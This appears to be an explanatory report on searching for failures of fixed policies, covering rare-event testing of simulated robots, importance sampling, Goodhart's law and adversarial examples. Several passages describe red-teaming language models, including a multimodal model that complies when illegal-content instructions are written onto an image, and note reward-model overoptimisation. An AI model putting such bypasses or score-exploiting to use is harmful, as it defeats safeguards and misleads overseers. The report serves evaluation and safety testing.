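# Finding a Policy's Failures by Optimising Against It

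## What does it mean to search for inputs that make a fixed policy fail?

Searching for a trained system's failures means using an optimisation algorithm to look for the situations in which it does worst, rather than averaging its results over typical situations, as tests usually do. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to stay on its feet. From randomly drawn starting poses, it fell only about once in 110,000 runs. When they favoured poses that were likely to make it fall, they needed about 33 runs to find one from which it fell.

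The robot's controller is a policy, which is a rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into what it does next. In this case the rule is a neural network. A chatbot's language model is also a policy, one that takes in text and produces text. The policy under test is the target, and the searcher is the algorithm, model or game opponent that looks for its failures. (Many papers write "victim" for the target and "adversary" or "attacker" for the searcher, even when nobody means any harm.) The searcher chooses an input, such as a starting pose, a maze, an opponent's moves or a prompt. A judge then gives the run a failure score, a number that is higher the worse the target did. For the humanoid, the judge is a single simulator check of whether the head has dropped below 0.7 metres. For a chatbot, it may be a person, a word filter or a second language model. Failures with the same cause or pattern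 make up a failure mode. If a robot falls from a thousand slightly different poses, each time because it steps too late, those falls are all one failure mode.

### The search as an optimisation problem

Let X be the set of inputs that the searcher may choose from, and let Z stand for all the chance in a run that nobody controls, such as noise in the simulator or randomness in the target's own choice of actions. A run from input x receives the failure score s(x, Z). The searcher wants the input with the highest expected score:

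maximise F(x) = E_Z[ s(x, Z) ] over all x in X, with the target fixed.

When the score is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else, F(x) is the probability that the target fails from x. The formula does not reward variety. Uesato and colleagues note that a searcher who knew F would find a failure fastest by running the target repeatedly on the input with the highest F(x) until it failed.

A score of 0 or 1 also gives the searcher little information when failures are rare, because almost every run scores 0. Testers of robots, cars and aircraft therefore use graded scores where they can. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rule that two planes must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The grade at each moment is the larger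 of two numbers, the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. The smallest grade during the flight is the margin of safety, and a margin below zero means the planes broke the rule. The failure score is this margin with its sign flipped. Margins of 20 feet and 2,000 feet are both passes, but the searcher can use the smaller one to decide where to try next. Quantities with large values, here the horizontal distance, can dominate the score, but testers can rescale them if they know the ranges.

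The input can be much bigger than a starting state. When the searcher is an opponent in a game, x is a whole policy. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that a fixed target turns a two-player game into a one-player problem, because the target's replies become part of the environment. The searcher can then learn to exploit them by ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. For language models, the searcher in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) picks a set of prompts. It maximises their summed scores under a cap on the number of prompts. To add the variety that the plain formula ignores, the set must also meet a minimum level of diversity and a minimum share of threat categories in which at least one prompt succeeds.

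The meaning of any failure found also depends on which inputs someone chooses to include in X. Uesato and colleagues took their starting poses from recordings of another controller that had stayed upright, so that a fall would not simply result from an impossible pose. Gleave and colleagues similarly note that pedestrians and other drivers can change a car's camera image by moving, but cannot alter arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear.

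### Why the target stays fixed

Gleave and colleagues observe that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training does not introduce new faults. A search against the frozen model therefore tests the same model that people will use, and any failure it finds will remain as long as the model stays frozen.

If the target could instead learn during the search, F would change after every run, and an input that made one version of the target fail might not work on the next. The search method and the target would both be adapting to each other. Developers do retrain on the failures they find, but they do this as a separate step, which produces a new target that needs a new search.

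Keeping the target fixed means fixing its settings as well as its weights. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the settings around a language model as part of the target system, so changing them produces a different target. These settings include the hidden instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word) and the limit on length. The model that outsiders test is also not always the one released. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may change so much in the weeks before release that the tested version is a poor guide to the final one.

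### Finding a failure, measuring its frequency, proving there is none

A tester may want to find a failure, learn how often failures happen, or show that there are none. These goals need different evidence, and it is easy to cite a result about one as if it applied to another.

Finding a failure means producing some x in X on which the target fails. Engineers call this falsification. A single failing run is enough to falsify any rule of the form "this bad thing never happens". No finite run can falsify a rule of the form "this good thing eventually happens", but adding a deadline makes it possible. Corso and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must come within ten feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds.

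Measuring how often a policy fails requires a reference distribution P, which gives the probability of each input in use. The failure probability is then p = E[F(x)], with x drawn from P, so it depends on P as well as on the policy. In the humanoid test, the failure rate of 1 in 110,000 describes the robot under one distribution of poses, while the 33 runs describe how good the searcher was. Searching for the most likely failure falls between the two goals, because it uses P to prefer ordinary accidents over freak ones but still returns an example rather than a rate. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such searches tend to converge on one failure, often the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

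To show that no failure exists, the tester must establish a claim about every x in X. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) stresses that no finite number of queries can guarantee this without further assumptions. Such a guarantee requires formal verification, a mathematical proof about the system's internals, which is hard to scale to large networks. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also treats falsification, probability estimation and formal methods as separate families of technique. The distinction is less clear in practice. Corso and colleagues write that engineers deem a system safe if "adequate exploration" has turned up no failure, so the judgement depends heavily on what counts as adequate.

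A similar confusion arises in language-model testing, where the usual statistic is the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successful. A rate of 65% is measured on attacks that somebody built to succeed. Ordinary users send very few of those, so the rate shouldn't be read as the probability that the model fails in ordinary use. Chouldechova and colleagues add that the judge is only a proxy for the real criterion, which might be an expert's ruling on whether a response broke a company's safety policy.

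### How much random testing can miss

Random testing means running the target on inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, without steering towards failure. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs show no failure at all is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). For a policy that fails once in 100,000 runs:

| Random test runs | Chance of seeing no failure |
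|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 200,000 | 14% |
| 300,000 | 5% |

So 10,000 clean runs are what a tester should expect from this policy, faults and all. A 95% chance of seeing even one failure takes about 300,000 runs. In general the number is 3/p, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. (An appendix by Uesato and colleagues puts the chance of seeing nothing in 2/p runs above one half; their own formula gives about 14%.)

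The same calculation, done in reverse, gives an upper bound on p when testing finds no failures. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times this policy's true rate. If the policy then goes into a product that runs it a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

For the humanoid, 3/p comes to 330,000 runs, more than the robot's entire training took. Uesato and colleagues also imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving. The company would need to know that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles, which by the rule above takes about 300 million miles of test driving without a crash. A guided search avoids the need for so many runs by not drawing its inputs from P, but for the same reason its hit rate can't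 be used as an estimate of p.

### What the searcher can see of the target

Evaluators call it black-box access when the searcher sees only the policy's outputs. The searcher can then try inputs, look at the scores and vary whichever inputs came closest to a failure. It can also develop an input on a different model whose internals are open, then test whether it works on the policy too. Seeing output probabilities helps because they can show progress before the outputs change. For example, a language model might refuse a request every time while the probability that it starts to comply rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. A searcher that sees this can keep making changes that raise the probability. This kind of partial access is called grey-box access.

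White-box access means access to the whole system, including its gradients and activations. A gradient shows how to change each number in the input to raise the failure score, so one calculation replaces a great many trial runs. Activations are the numbers inside the network between input and output. A searcher who can change them directly may make the target fail without finding an input that causes the failure. Casper and colleagues recommend this method for failures that are hard to trigger through inputs. A failure found this way does not show whether any real input would produce the same internal state.

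In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), each level of access includes the ones below it. The borders between levels are a little vague. Casper and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen data) as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box. Outside evaluators often get only outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and only at the developer's discretion. They also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice regards 20 business days as appropriate for most models.

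In a simulator, the searcher's access also depends on whether they can control the world around the target. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool that lets the searcher set the starting state of a run, which most simulators' standard interfaces do not allow.

Researchers disagree about how much gradients matter. Casper and colleagues argue that gradient methods find kinds of failure that other methods would almost never find, such as prompts that look like gibberish to a person. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), drawing on experience at Microsoft, report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that simple tricks often work as well or better, and that real attackers seldom use gradients. Both can be right because they have different goals. Simple tricks are a reasonable place to start for predicting what attackers will do next month,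 but someone who wants to know what failures exist has reason to use every kind of access available.

### Red-teaming and benchmarks

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to learn its weaknesses. The term came to AI from military exercises by way of computer security. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* broadly as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the practice's scope, structure or criteria, and raises the concern that some of it is done for show. Optimising against a fixed policy is one form of red-teaming. Much of the rest is people writing prompts by hand.

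People are good at changing the search problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that reads both text and images. It usually refused when they typed a request for illegal content, but often complied when they wrote the instructions onto a picture instead. They found this failure by thinking to include pictures in X, the set of inputs to search, and needed no optimiser. An algorithm searches the X it is given using the score it is given, and so far people have mostly chosen both.

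A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed list of inputs with a fixed scoring method. Every model faces the same inputs, which makes comparison easy, but the benchmark's makers chose them before the target existed, and they do not adapt to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a benchmark can only measure harms its makers had already thought of.

Algorithms have tended to do better than people when both have attacked the same targets. Wei and colleagues report that their search found 47 validated failures in one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, while human experts with the same query budget found 12, though Wei and colleagues used their own scoring rubric. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), human testers often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs that white-box search finds, and the most capable language models search as well as experienced people.

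Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysing 214,271 attempts on 30 security puzzles hosted by their company, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand, although those working by hand were sometimes faster on puzzles that needed a creative idea. Users chose whether to automate, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group. It may also reflect how long they kept trying, since the researchers labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated. About 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried.

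## How is this search related to Goodhart's law and to adversarial examples?

A developer who trusts a policy because it tests well on average is using the average as a stand-in for good behaviour on every input. Goodhart's law is that such stand-ins tend to fail once someone optimises against them. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy in 1975 that a "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on AI alignment, gives the example of a rule that banks must hold 3% capital reserves under some exact definition. Accountants adjust the banks' balance sheets to fit the definition, and the reserve figure becomes a worse guide to whether a bank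 is sound.

### Four variants of the law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. The basketball examples below come from Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for upward errors in it | Height helps in basketball, but the best player was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer would probably play worse |
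| Extremal | Extreme values of the measure occur in conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Someone raises the measure in a way that does not raise the goal | A person who wants to be taller takes up basketball, because players are tall |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

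The regressional variant is the mildest, and it is unavoidable because every inexact measure has errors. If it is the only variant present, the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice, though the chooser should expect its true value to be lower than its score. The extremal variant is harder to predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the regressional variant to interpolating among known data points and the extremal variant to extrapolating beyond them, where behaviour can change sharply.

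A search for a policy's failures is a case of adversarial Goodhart, because the searcher wants the policy to do badly. It is often a case of extremal Goodhart too, because many of the inputs it finds are unlike anything in the policy's training. A search can be both because Garrabrant defines the adversarial variant by the agents involved and the others mostly by statistics, as *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* points out. Causal Goodhart hardly arises, because searching a frozen policy does not change how it behaves.

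### What the search optimises

Let F(x) again be the probability that the target fails on input x, and let p be the average of F(x) over the reference distribution. The target's true reliability on x is 1 − F(x), but a developer who knows only the test average expects 1 − p on every input. On a particular x, that expectation is too high by

(1 − p) − (1 − F(x)) = F(x) − p.

Since p is the same for every x, the input with the highest F(x) is also the one for which the average is most misleading to the developer. A searcher that maximises F therefore also maximises the error in the measure.

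In the usual case of Goodhart's law, a designer has an agent raise a measure in order to reach a goal, and the resulting error is unintended. For example, developers train a chatbot's language model to score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could go wrong if informative answers also tend to be long. The reward model may learn to favour length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

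Arbital's article emphasises that this happens under "neutral" optimisation, with no ill will involved. In its example, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are off by about $2 (one standard deviation). The other five lose $20 each, and the agent's estimates of them are off by about $100. If the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, it will pick a losing one about nine times in ten, because the badly estimated actions produce the largest overestimates.

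### When a high score is mostly error

The harm done by the error depends on its distribution. Manheim and Garrabrant write the simplest case as M = G + error, where G is a candidate's true value, M is its measured value and the error is random noise. Suppose G and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone measures 10,000 candidate policies and keeps the one with the highest M.

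The variances of independent quantities add, so M has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's M is about 3.85 × 1.41, or 5.4 standard deviations of G. Because G and the error have equal variance, each contributes half of that on average, which makes the winner's true value about 2.7 and its error about 2.7.

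The winner's true value is well below its score but still far above that of a typical candidate, which is 0, so choosing by M was sensible. If a searcher could instead rank the same candidates by error alone, it would pick one with a larger error, about 3.85, and in this model that candidate's true value would be 0 on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study whether M and G stay correlated among the top fraction of candidates by M as that fraction shrinks. They call it weak Goodhart when the correlation falls to zero, so that stricter selection is useless, and strong Goodhart when the correlation turns negative, so that stricter selection is harmful.

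With normal errors, the correlation provably goes to zero, but very slowly. In the example above, it is 0.71 across all candidates and still roughly 0.2 among the top one in 10,000. With exponential errors and a goal bounded between 0 and 1, the expected goal value rises and then levels off as selection gets stricter.

Power-law errors are worse. Their density falls off only as x^(−β), so very large errors are far more common than under a bell curve. Above a high enough bar m, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that a candidate of true value g that passes the bar has an expected measure of

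m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

Among the candidates that pass, those with a lower goal value g tend to have higher scores. A poor candidate needs a huge error to pass, and under a power law, errors that exceed a high threshold do so by an average amount proportional to that threshold. If g is confined between 0 and 1, its expected value first rises as selection tightens, then falls sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection.

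El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how strict selection can be. If ρ is the ordinary correlation between measure and goal, keeping a fraction of candidates smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 would usually count as excellent, but by this rule it only justifies keeping the top 14% or more. Keeping the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is not general. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, selection starts to do harm only when it keeps about one candidate in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail of the two, the measure becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring candidates.

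They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly users become attached to what they have already seen. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure and the users' actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored best on the designers' measure had a user satisfaction score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the setting that was best for users.

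Most of these theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They prove that when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation still vanishes at the highest values of M, but the goal keeps rising. They call this benign Goodhart. They then construct a case in which the goal is exponential, the error follows a power law, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is small. In this case, selecting for M drives the expected goal towards zero, its lowest possible value. A lighter error tail makes the decline faster, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. How the error depends on the goal can thus matter as much as how heavy the error's tail is.

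A policy's failures are much closer to this dependent case than to the independent one. The error F(x) − p is largest where the policy is least reliable. Its distribution can also be far from normal, even though the error cannot exceed 1. Suppose each starting pose of the humanoid from the opening example either always leads to a fall or never does. With one fall in 110,000 runs, the standard deviation of the outcome is about 0.003, so a fall lies more than 300 standard deviations from the mean, and a tester who assumed a normal distribution would rule it out.

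For graded failure scores, the tail of the error distribution also determines how much a longer search can gain. If errors are normal, increasing the number of random candidates from 10,000 to a million raises the expected largest error from 3.85 standard deviations to 4.86. If errors follow a power law with β = 3.5, the same increase makes the largest error about six times as large.

### Adversarial examples, from pixels to policies

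Research on adversarial examples came to the same problem through computer security. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace this research from attacks on spam filters in 2004 to attacks on image classifiers about a decade later. In the best-known early result, Szegedy and colleagues took a picture that a leading image classifier labelled correctly and changed its pixels so slightly that a person could see no difference. The classifier gave the new picture a different label.

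In a standard version of the adversarial example problem, the attacker receives an ordinary image x with the correct label y, and may add any change δ whose size stays below a small limit ε. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises the classifier's loss, L(x + δ, y), which rises as the classifier's output gets further from the correct label. In this report's terms, the loss is the failure score, and the set of inputs X is the set of images within ε of x.

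Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, carried the method over to agents that play video games. They used the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss once and then moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L).

A game frame has no correct label, so "Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" treats the policy's own preferred action as the right answer and alters the frame to push the policy away from it. The paper tests this method on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with policies from three training algorithms, and all were vulnerable. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, cut the score by half or more. Saving the frame as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase a change that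 small.

When Huang and colleagues let the attacker change a few pixels a lot instead, scores fell further. In Pong, the best such change added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. Changes computed on one policy also lowered the scores of other policies trained for the same game, though by less.

The small-change limit began to look arbitrary once researchers asked what real attackers do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, and found no compelling case. They point out that an attacker trying to fool self-driving cars could knock over a stop sign more easily than put subtle marks on it, which was a popular worry at the time. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop or re-film the picture to get past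 copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers build their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

Gilmer and colleagues therefore adopt a wider definition, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make ...", however far it is from ordinary data. On images of handwritten digits, they tested a defence that no one had broken under the standard rules. They could fool it by drawing a randomly oriented line across the digit, and the median number of tries was six. The wider definition is the one that fits a search over starting poses, mazes or prompts, and it also covers an opponent whose moves confuse a game-playing policy.

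However, the small limit had also made failures easy to recognise. If a picture of a cat changes by an invisible amount, it is still a picture of a cat, so the attacker already knows the right answer. Without the limit, a separate judge has to decide whether the target really failed. It is easy to tell that a robot has fallen over, but much harder to tell whether a chatbot's answer is a failure. A searcher may also learn to exploit the judge instead of the target.

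Rando and colleagues explain why research on language models almost always puts no limit on how much an attack can change the input. A harmful answer from a chatbot is a failure whatever the prompt was, but turning a picture of a cat into one of a dog doesn't reveal a failure in an image classifier, because the correct label changes too. They add that even the original problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved.

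### Maxwell's objection

Gilmer and colleagues call adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with their criticism of the field but thinks the analogy is only an intuition pump. In ordinary Goodhart, the AI itself picks an input to maximise something, with no adversary looking for inputs it handles badly. Maxwell grants that the AI might pick such an input, but he sees little in common between the two problems beyond the existence of these inputs, which is true of any model with an error rate above zero.

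Maxwell illustrates the last point with a model that is 99% accurate and a second model, with unrelated errors, that is 99.9% accurate. The attacker runs both and looks for inputs on which they disagree. If each question has two possible answers, 100,000 inputs divide up like this:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 98,901 | 99 |
| First model wrong | 999 | 1 |

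The models disagree on 1,098 inputs, and the first model is wrong on 999 of them, or about 91%. The attacker has found nearly all of the first model's errors without knowing any of the correct answers. Maxwell concludes that solving adversarial examples completely would mean reaching 100% accuracy on every problem, and that this makes it a poor research target.

The example assumes that the two models err independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the case where they do not. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of inputs on which both are wrong is

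p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ).

In Maxwell's example, assuming independent errors makes little difference. The second model makes only 100 errors, so shared errors can hide at most 100 of the first model's 1,000. The assumption matters much more when the two models are about equally good. For models from different families, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.26, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activations. If two models with 1% error rates had that correlation, they would share about 27% of their errors, compared with 1% if they were independent. An attacker looking for disagreements would miss all the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so the problem may grow as models improve.

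A commenter called Gurkenglas replied that the argument proves too much. Suppose a cat detector also labels close-ups of the sun as cats. A perfect detector would not, but Gurkenglas would not call those pictures adversarial examples, because they are far from any likely starting image. Maxwell answered that they do count under the broad definition, as long as an adversary can find them. The two disagree about the definition, and the broad one is more useful for testing a policy, because a tester would want to know about the sun errors if the camera might ever point at the sky.

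Maxwell's point about error rates is correct, but it leaves out how easy the errors are to find. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, made this argument in a dissenting passage of that paper. He thought that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models than how much of the input space they fill. The fast gradient sign method, for example, leads to a vanishingly small part of that space that very probably contains an error. The rest of the paper gives some support to both sides, citing an experiment on an artificial, high-dimensional dataset in which an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model failed on fewer than one test input in 100 million. So a tiny error rate does not protect a policy from a capable searcher, and two policies with the same rate may take very different amounts of work to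 break.

A more serious difference is that nothing in the robot's surroundings is trying to make it fall. Whether it ever gets into a pose from which it falls depends on where it walks. Maxwell proposes a contest that is closer to ordinary Goodhart. A program receives labelled data from an unknown function, chooses the input where it guesses the function is highest, and loses points according to how far the true value there falls short of the maximum. Maxwell notes that the usual adversarial setting is a special case of this contest, in which someone inspects the program and then leaves it only two options, chosen to deceive it. He thinks this rarely happens in the real world.

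Some policies do search, however. In a comment on Arbital's article, Sören Mind (2017) considers an AI that uses a neural network to estimate how good a situation is, and then arranges the situation to make the estimate as high as possible. He calls this "just the standard problem of adversarial examples", with the AI as the attacker and its own network as the target. For such an agent the analogy is exact. A planner that checks thousands of possible actions against a learned score will tend to choose actions that the score overrates, even if nobody intends harm. A tester who searches that score for errors is deliberately looking for the same overrated actions.

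The analogy is weakest for a policy that only reacts to what its surroundings happen to supply. Many products fall in between, because their users do some searching for failures themselves. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that people had posted after fooling a phone app meant to recognise hot dogs, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Those people, who presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning, tried things until something worked.

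## How are rare failures found when the policy runs in a simulator?

In a simulator, a searcher can choose the starting conditions of a run, repeat it as often as it likes and check automatically whether the policy failed. Failures are still hard to find because a good policy succeeds on nearly every run. Engineers have methods for rare events, such as the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the sampling towards the runs that came closest to failure. Uesato and colleagues could not use it because they scored each run only as 1 for a failure or 0 for a success, so no successful run counted as closer to failure than another. Failures were so rare that they would have needed well over 300,000 runs to collect enough to guide the sampling.

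### Learning from weaker versions of the target

Uesato and colleagues instead used data from earlier in the agent's training, when the humanoid fell far more often. Those falls help identify which starting poses are hard. The researchers logged the starting pose and outcome of the training runs, then trained a second neural network, the failure predictor, on these records. The predictor's inputs are the starting pose, how far training had got, and how much random noise the training program was adding to the agent's actions. Its output is the probability of a fall. For the finished agent, this output is f(x), an estimate of the true failure probability F(x).

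Computing f takes much less time than simulating a run, so the searcher can use it to choose which runs to simulate. It draws 10,000 poses from the reference distribution, computes f for each, and runs the target only from the pose with the highest value. If the robot stays up, the searcher draws another 10,000 poses and tries again. Uesato and colleagues ran the same procedure on a simulated racing car. The input was the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The searcher drew 1,000 tracks at a time.

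The searcher draws poses at random instead of looking for the single pose with the highest f anywhere, because that pose may be hard to find and f may be wrong about it. As in the previous section, the harder a searcher optimises an estimate, the more it selects for the estimate's errors. Fresh random draws also spread the runs over different poses. The search in these experiments could have optimised harder, since drawing ten times as many candidates per run cut the number of runs by roughly half, and drawing a tenth as many made the search four to five times slower.

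The table gives median results over five separately trained agents for each task.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Speed-up in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
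| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Speed-up in time, with predictor training | 27 times | 61 times |

The speed-up in time is much smaller than the speed-up in runs, mostly because the predictor takes time to train. The speed-up in runs matters more when each run needs a real car and a test driver. The humanoid trained for a little under 300,000 episodes, and a random test with a quarter as many episodes would more likely than not have shown no falls.

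### From a biased search to a failure rate

Finding a fall every 33 runs doesn't by itself show how often the robot falls in use. But if testers know how strongly the search favoured each input, they can correct for this using a method called importance sampling.

With P(x) again the probability of input x under the reference distribution, the failure probability is

p = Σ P(x) F(x),

summed over all inputs (for continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral). Now let Q(x) be another distribution, the proposal, which favours inputs that look dangerous. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) changes nothing:

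p = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · F(x).

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from Q, so the tester can estimate it by drawing n inputs from Q, running the target on each, counting every failure as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, and dividing the total by n. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the weight of the run. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every input on which the target could fail in use.

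Suppose a failure happens once in a million runs under P, and the proposal raises that to once in a hundred. Each failure then has a weight of 1/10,000. If the tester sees 10 failures in 1,000 runs, the estimate is

10 × (1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Random testing would need about a million runs to see this failure even once.

Some proposals give much steadier estimates than others. The best proposal is the one that minimises the variance of a single run's contribution. Since its mean is p whatever the proposal, this amounts to minimising its mean square. A run's outcome is 0 or 1, so squaring the outcome leaves it unchanged, and the mean square is

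Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)]² · F(x) = Σ P(x)² F(x) / Q(x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least (Σ P(x)√F(x))², with equality exactly when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√F(x).

Without the square root, sampling in proportion to P(x)F(x) can do no better than random testing. Suppose a robot has only two starting poses, equally common in use, and always falls from pose A but falls only once in 100 runs from pose B. A proposal proportional to P(x)F(x) picks B about once in 101 runs, so a fall from B turns up only about once in 10,000 runs, and then counts 100 times as much as a fall from A. These rare, heavily weighted falls raise the estimate's variance per run to 0.25, exactly what random testing gives. With the square root, B gets a tenth as many runs as A and the variance drops to about 0.05. If chance played no part and each pose led either always or never to a fall, F(x) would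 equal its own square root, and the best proposal would draw only failing poses.

F(x) is unknown, so Uesato and colleagues use the predictor's f(x) instead. They draw an input from P, keep it with probability √f(x), and otherwise discard it without running the target. Each kept input gets weight Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over many draws from P. Errors in f make the method less efficient but do not bias the estimate, provided f stays above zero. Replacing the square root with a power above 1/2 may work better when f tends to be too high, as may a power below 1/2 when f tends to be too low.

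Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 runs with this method on the driving test, compared with 11,000 with random testing. On the humanoid test, it took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. These are reductions of about 14 and 34 times, far smaller than the reductions of 198 and 3,100 times for finding a single failure. A search for one failure can keep returning to the worst inputs, but an estimate of the rate has to include every way in which the target fails.

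Suppose the example above has a second failure mode, also with a probability of one in a million, but the proposal neglects it and makes it ten times rarer instead of more common. In 1,000 runs, the tester has only a one in 10,000 chance of seeing it, so the estimate will almost always be one in a million, half the true total. If the second failure does appear, it has a weight of 10, and that one run raises the estimate to about 1%. The method is right on average because occasional huge overestimates balance many underestimates, but that doesn't help a tester who does only one set of 1,000 runs.

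Uesato and colleagues argue that their proposal reached all the important failures, because otherwise the estimates would have varied greatly. The argument is convincing for their two tasks, where they had measured the true rates separately with 5 million random runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. A tester who cannot run such a check may see a steady estimate and be unable to tell that it is too low.

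The same estimates helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in its training and tried to pick the most reliable. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so they could not be ranked. Using the guided estimates, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select. The last version was not necessarily the best, because reliability went up and down during training. Falls were so rare in random training episodes that training had little effect on how often they happened.

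### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

The whole method depends on weaker versions of an agent failing in ways related to the finished one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which the failure probability is a product:

F(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ).

Here g(x) is how hard the starting pose is and h(θ) is how failure-prone version θ of the agent is. If an early version falls 100 times as often as the final one, its records contain 100 times as many falls from which to learn g. Even a large error in the predictor's estimate of h does no harm, because it multiplies every value of f by the same factor. The ranking of poses stays the same, and the factor cancels between Z and √f(x) in the failure-rate estimate.

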